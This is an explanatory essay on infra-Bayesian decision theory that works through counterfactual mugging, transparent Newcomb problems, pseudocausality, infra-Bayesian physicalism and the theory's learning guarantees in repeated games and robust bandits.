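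A Bayesian also keeps the histories that fit but discards the rest. With only one environment, this doesn't affect her decision, because the discarded part is the same for every option still open to her. With several environments, the discarded parts can differ and can determine which environment is worst.

This is what happens in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent starts with $100, as in Dai's version, and the coin lands heads. Each environment keeps a weight of 1/2 for heads and gains an offset for tails:

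- If Omega predicted "pay", she would have had $10,100 on tails, so the offset is ½ × $10,100 = $5,050.
- If Omega predicted "refuse", she would have had $100 on tails, so the offset is ½ × $100 = $50.

She now compares her two acts:

| After seeing heads | Omega predicted "pay" | Omega predicted "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ × $0 + $5,050 = $5,050 | Nirvana | $5,050 |
| Refuse | Nirvana | ½ × $100 + $50 = $100 | $100 |

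She pays. The worst-case value of each policy is the same as its value before the toss, so she has no reason to change her plan. If she left out the offsets, paying would be worth $0 and refusing $50, so she would refuse.

In the two-copy game, the offset also depends on what she would do in the branch she doesn't see. Suppose she sees "1" and her policy is to answer B on "2". If she answers A, the only environment without Nirvana is the one in which the copies differ, and her value is $10, made up of ½ × $10 for this branch and an offset of ½ × $10 for the other. If she answers B, the only environment without Nirvana is the one in which both copies answer B, and her value is $0. So she answers A, which is her part of the best policy, even though she has already seen her number.

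The rule makes precise how an agent can take account of an observation and still act as she would have wanted to beforehand. It doesn't give her a new reason to act that way, and anyone who thinks she should refuse after seeing heads will also reject the offset. Kosoy and Appel include the offset because they want her plans to stay consistent over time.

An infra-Bayesian agent also does things that critics of FDT find absurd. Suppose the environments in MacAskill's Bomb case include the predictor's simulation, and the simulated agent sees a bomb. If the prediction was "Right" and the real agent takes Left, she reaches Nirvana. If the prediction was "Left", she burns only when the predictor has made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. She therefore takes Left, the box with the bomb, as an updateless agent does.

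### Predictions about what never happens

Murphy avoids a wrong prediction only if the agent might do something that contradicts it. This causes a problem when the prediction concerns a situation the agent never reaches, because the agent then has no chance to contradict it.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box B is full. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent takes the $1,000 if box B is empty.

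| On seeing a full box | Predictor expected one-boxing, so box B is full | Predictor expected two-boxing, so box B is empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent gets $1,000 even though the prediction was wrong, since she would have taken only box B if it had been full. She sees an empty box and takes the $1,000, as the predictor expected her to in that case, so her action doesn't contradict the prediction and she never reaches Nirvana. Murphy can therefore leave box B empty whatever her policy is, and she has no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

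This problem violates *pseudocausality*. Suppose a distribution over histories is possible under one policy, and every history that could occur under that distribution also fits a second policy. Pseudocausality requires the distribution to be possible under the second policy too. For example, "Box B is empty and the agent takes $1,000" is possible if she would take both boxes when box B is full. It also fits the policy of taking only box B when box B is full, so pseudocausality requires it to be possible under that policy. The problem as stated rules this out.

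A small chance of error repairs this. Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, so that box B is sometimes full even when she expected two-boxing. An agent who would take only a full box B then has a 1% chance of contradicting that prediction. Since 1% of infinity is still infinite, Murphy has to choose the environment that expects one-boxing. Her worst case is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

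If she would take both boxes, her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She leaves the $1,000 behind, and would do so with any smaller chance of error above zero.

The infinite reward matters here because a finite one can't deter Murphy from every wrong prediction. With a 1% error rate, Murphy would prefer to predict a one-boxer correctly only if Nirvana were worth more than about $98.9 million. With an error rate of one in a million, Nirvana would have to be worth about $999 billion. Appel also describes a finite version, in which Nirvana pays the highest ordinary reward forever. He considers it cleaner mathematically, but it works only for predictions about situations that aren't too improbable or too far in the future.

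Many of the problems that motivated updateless choice satisfy pseudocausality. In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent's policy is, so there is always some chance that she will have to act on her policy. In XOR blackmail, a homeowner who would refuse to pay gets the letter if she has termites, and one who would pay gets it if she doesn't. If she could either have termites or not, there is always some chance that a wrong prediction will be exposed. The infra-Bayesian agent pays Omega and refuses the blackmailer.

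Kosoy also allows a transparent-box problem in which a perfect predictor fills box B if and only if she expects that the agent, on seeing it *empty*, would take only that box and leave the $1,000. If Murphy left the box empty, an agent with this policy would leave the $1,000 and contradict the prediction. So Murphy has to fill the box, and the agent can take both boxes for $1,001,000. The problem needs no error rate because the agent's choice would contradict the prediction in the bad outcome, where the box is empty.

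Kosoy leans towards saying that we shouldn't expect an agent to succeed in the problem with a perfect predictor and a full box. Suppose a hypothesis implies that the agent will never see a full box, and then she sees one. An agent who learns should reject the hypothesis and rely on her other hypotheses, but to follow UDT she would have to keep acting on the one she should reject. Kosoy thinks this takes updatelessness too far, and that pseudocausality should be part of what makes a decision problem fair. Yudkowsky and Soares left this notion of fairness imprecise.

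The critic of Nirvana replied that he expected learning agents to solve such problems despite the difficulty, but Kosoy suspected that someone could prove this impossible. Kosoy and Appel have also looked at versions of the theory with a weaker condition. One gives every situation at least an infinitesimal probability, so every wrong prediction carries some chance of Nirvana. Kosoy concedes that versions designed for this purpose may be contrived.

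Her argument is persuasive for an agent who has to discover what kind of world she is in, but less so for one who has been told the rules and has good reason to believe them. A tiny chance of error also reverses the recommendation, and it would be strange if a rational agent needed to know whether a predictor was perfect or only nearly perfect.

### Which copies is the agent responsible for?

Belief functions separate the agent from her environment, and the two interact only through her actions and observations. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* instead makes her part of the physical universe. A hypothesis is a joint belief about what programs return and what state the universe is in. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe runs, and the agent's losses depend on those computations.

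This changes what it means to suppose that the agent follows a policy π. Let G be her source code and h a history that she might remember. One option is to keep only the possibilities in which G(h) = π(h) for every h. Kosoy and Appel identify this option with updateless decision theory. It corresponds to UDT 1.1 because it fixes her answer to every history at once.

Kosoy and Appel reject the updateless definition because it makes the agent responsible for copies of herself with fake memories. Suppose someone starts a copy of her that remembers pressing a button she never pressed. Under the updateless definition, her policy has to take account of what that copy does. But she can't learn much from her memories if she must always allow for someone having invented them. In the revised definition, G(h) has to equal π(h) only if h is a real memory, meaning that the universe has computed her decisions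 at the earlier points in h.

Kosoy gives an example in which this leads to a different choice from UDT's. The agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box only if she would one-box whichever button she pressed. She isn't allowed to randomise. Suppose she presses A.

| After pressing A | She would one-box after B | She would two-box after B |
|---|---|---|
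| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 if the box could be full, but it is empty: $1,000 | $1,000 |

A UDT agent chooses both answers together, so she one-boxes after either button and gets the million. Kosoy says that a physicalist agent might two-box. This agent never intended to press B, so she regards the version of herself who pressed it as "not really me" and can't predict what that version would do. If she assumes the worst, one-boxing is worth $0 and two-boxing is worth $1,000.

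In a second example, the agent sees a red or green light before pressing a button. Omega fills the box if she would one-box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B. The light is always red. A UDT agent would one-box on green, so Omega fills the box. Because she sees red, she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. A physicalist agent might two-box on either colour. If she remembered a green light, she would conclude that her assumptions about the world were wrong.

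The first example is more troubling. The agent knows that she could have pressed B, and she loses $999,000 because she doesn't count herself as responsible for what she would have done next. But physicalist agents don't always do worse on these problems. Kosoy thinks a physicalist agent would take only box B in a repeated version of the transparent problem where the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so pseudocausality isn't quite the right test for these agents.

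Physicalism also restricts what an agent can want. Under its *monotonicity principle*, an agent's losses can't increase merely because the universe runs more computations. Most people would prefer that a computation amounting to somebody's torture never ran, but a physicalist agent can only be indifferent to it or favour it. Kosoy has called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework, and said every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. In 2025, Marcus Ogren published a revision of the theory that aims to do without the principle.

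### What can an infra-Bayesian agent guarantee?

Much of the case for infra-Bayesianism depends on its guarantees for agents who learn. If the true environment fits one of the hypotheses an agent can learn, then in the long run she should do at least as well as that hypothesis allows her to guarantee, even though it describes the environment incompletely. But if the hypothesis describes very little of the environment, the guarantee may be weak.

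David Matolcsi, who also wrote a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism, examined these results in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. He found the general guarantees then available "pretty weak", although he thought it plausible that the theory brings researchers closer to answering the question. Kosoy reportedly responds to doubts about the theory's relevance by saying that real agents needn't follow it exactly. She guesses we can still learn something useful about them by treating them as approximations to infra-Bayesian agents.

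Repeated games illustrate the weakness. An infra-Bayesian player can learn the rules and guarantee the *maximin* payoff, the most she can be sure of whatever her opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, that is only 1, which she can get by always defecting. Two such players could therefore each get only 1, even though both would get 2 by cooperating. Kosoy called this result disappointing.

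Kosoy has since worked on "infra-Bayesian haggling". She claims that its agents reach outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which would rule out mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. When she announced the result, she hadn't written out the full proof, and the result needed assumptions about the learning algorithm that she didn't yet fully understand. She added that the agents seem to proceed by trial and error, without really learning how their opponents think.

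Guarantees are also of limited use if the calculations take too long. Kosoy and Pathak study this in *robust bandits*, where a learner repeatedly picks an option, called an arm. An adversary then picks a probability distribution from that arm's credal set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. She knows the possible hypotheses but not which one is true. Her *regret* after T rounds is

R = T · V* − expected total reward

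where V* is the most that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee in each round.

For one class of these problems, with linear rewards and constraints, they give an efficient algorithm whose regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, total regret would be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so average regret per round would fall from 0.01 to 0.001. But several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for any of them would yield efficient algorithms for a large class of problems for which none is known.

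In a robust bandit, the credal set depends only on the arm the learner picks, not on what it would have done in another situation. Counterfactual mugging requires hypotheses with hidden states, such as a coin toss and a prediction that affect what the agent sees later. Before the bandit results, Kosoy wrote that nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for such infra-Bayesian hypotheses, though she thought one very likely exists.
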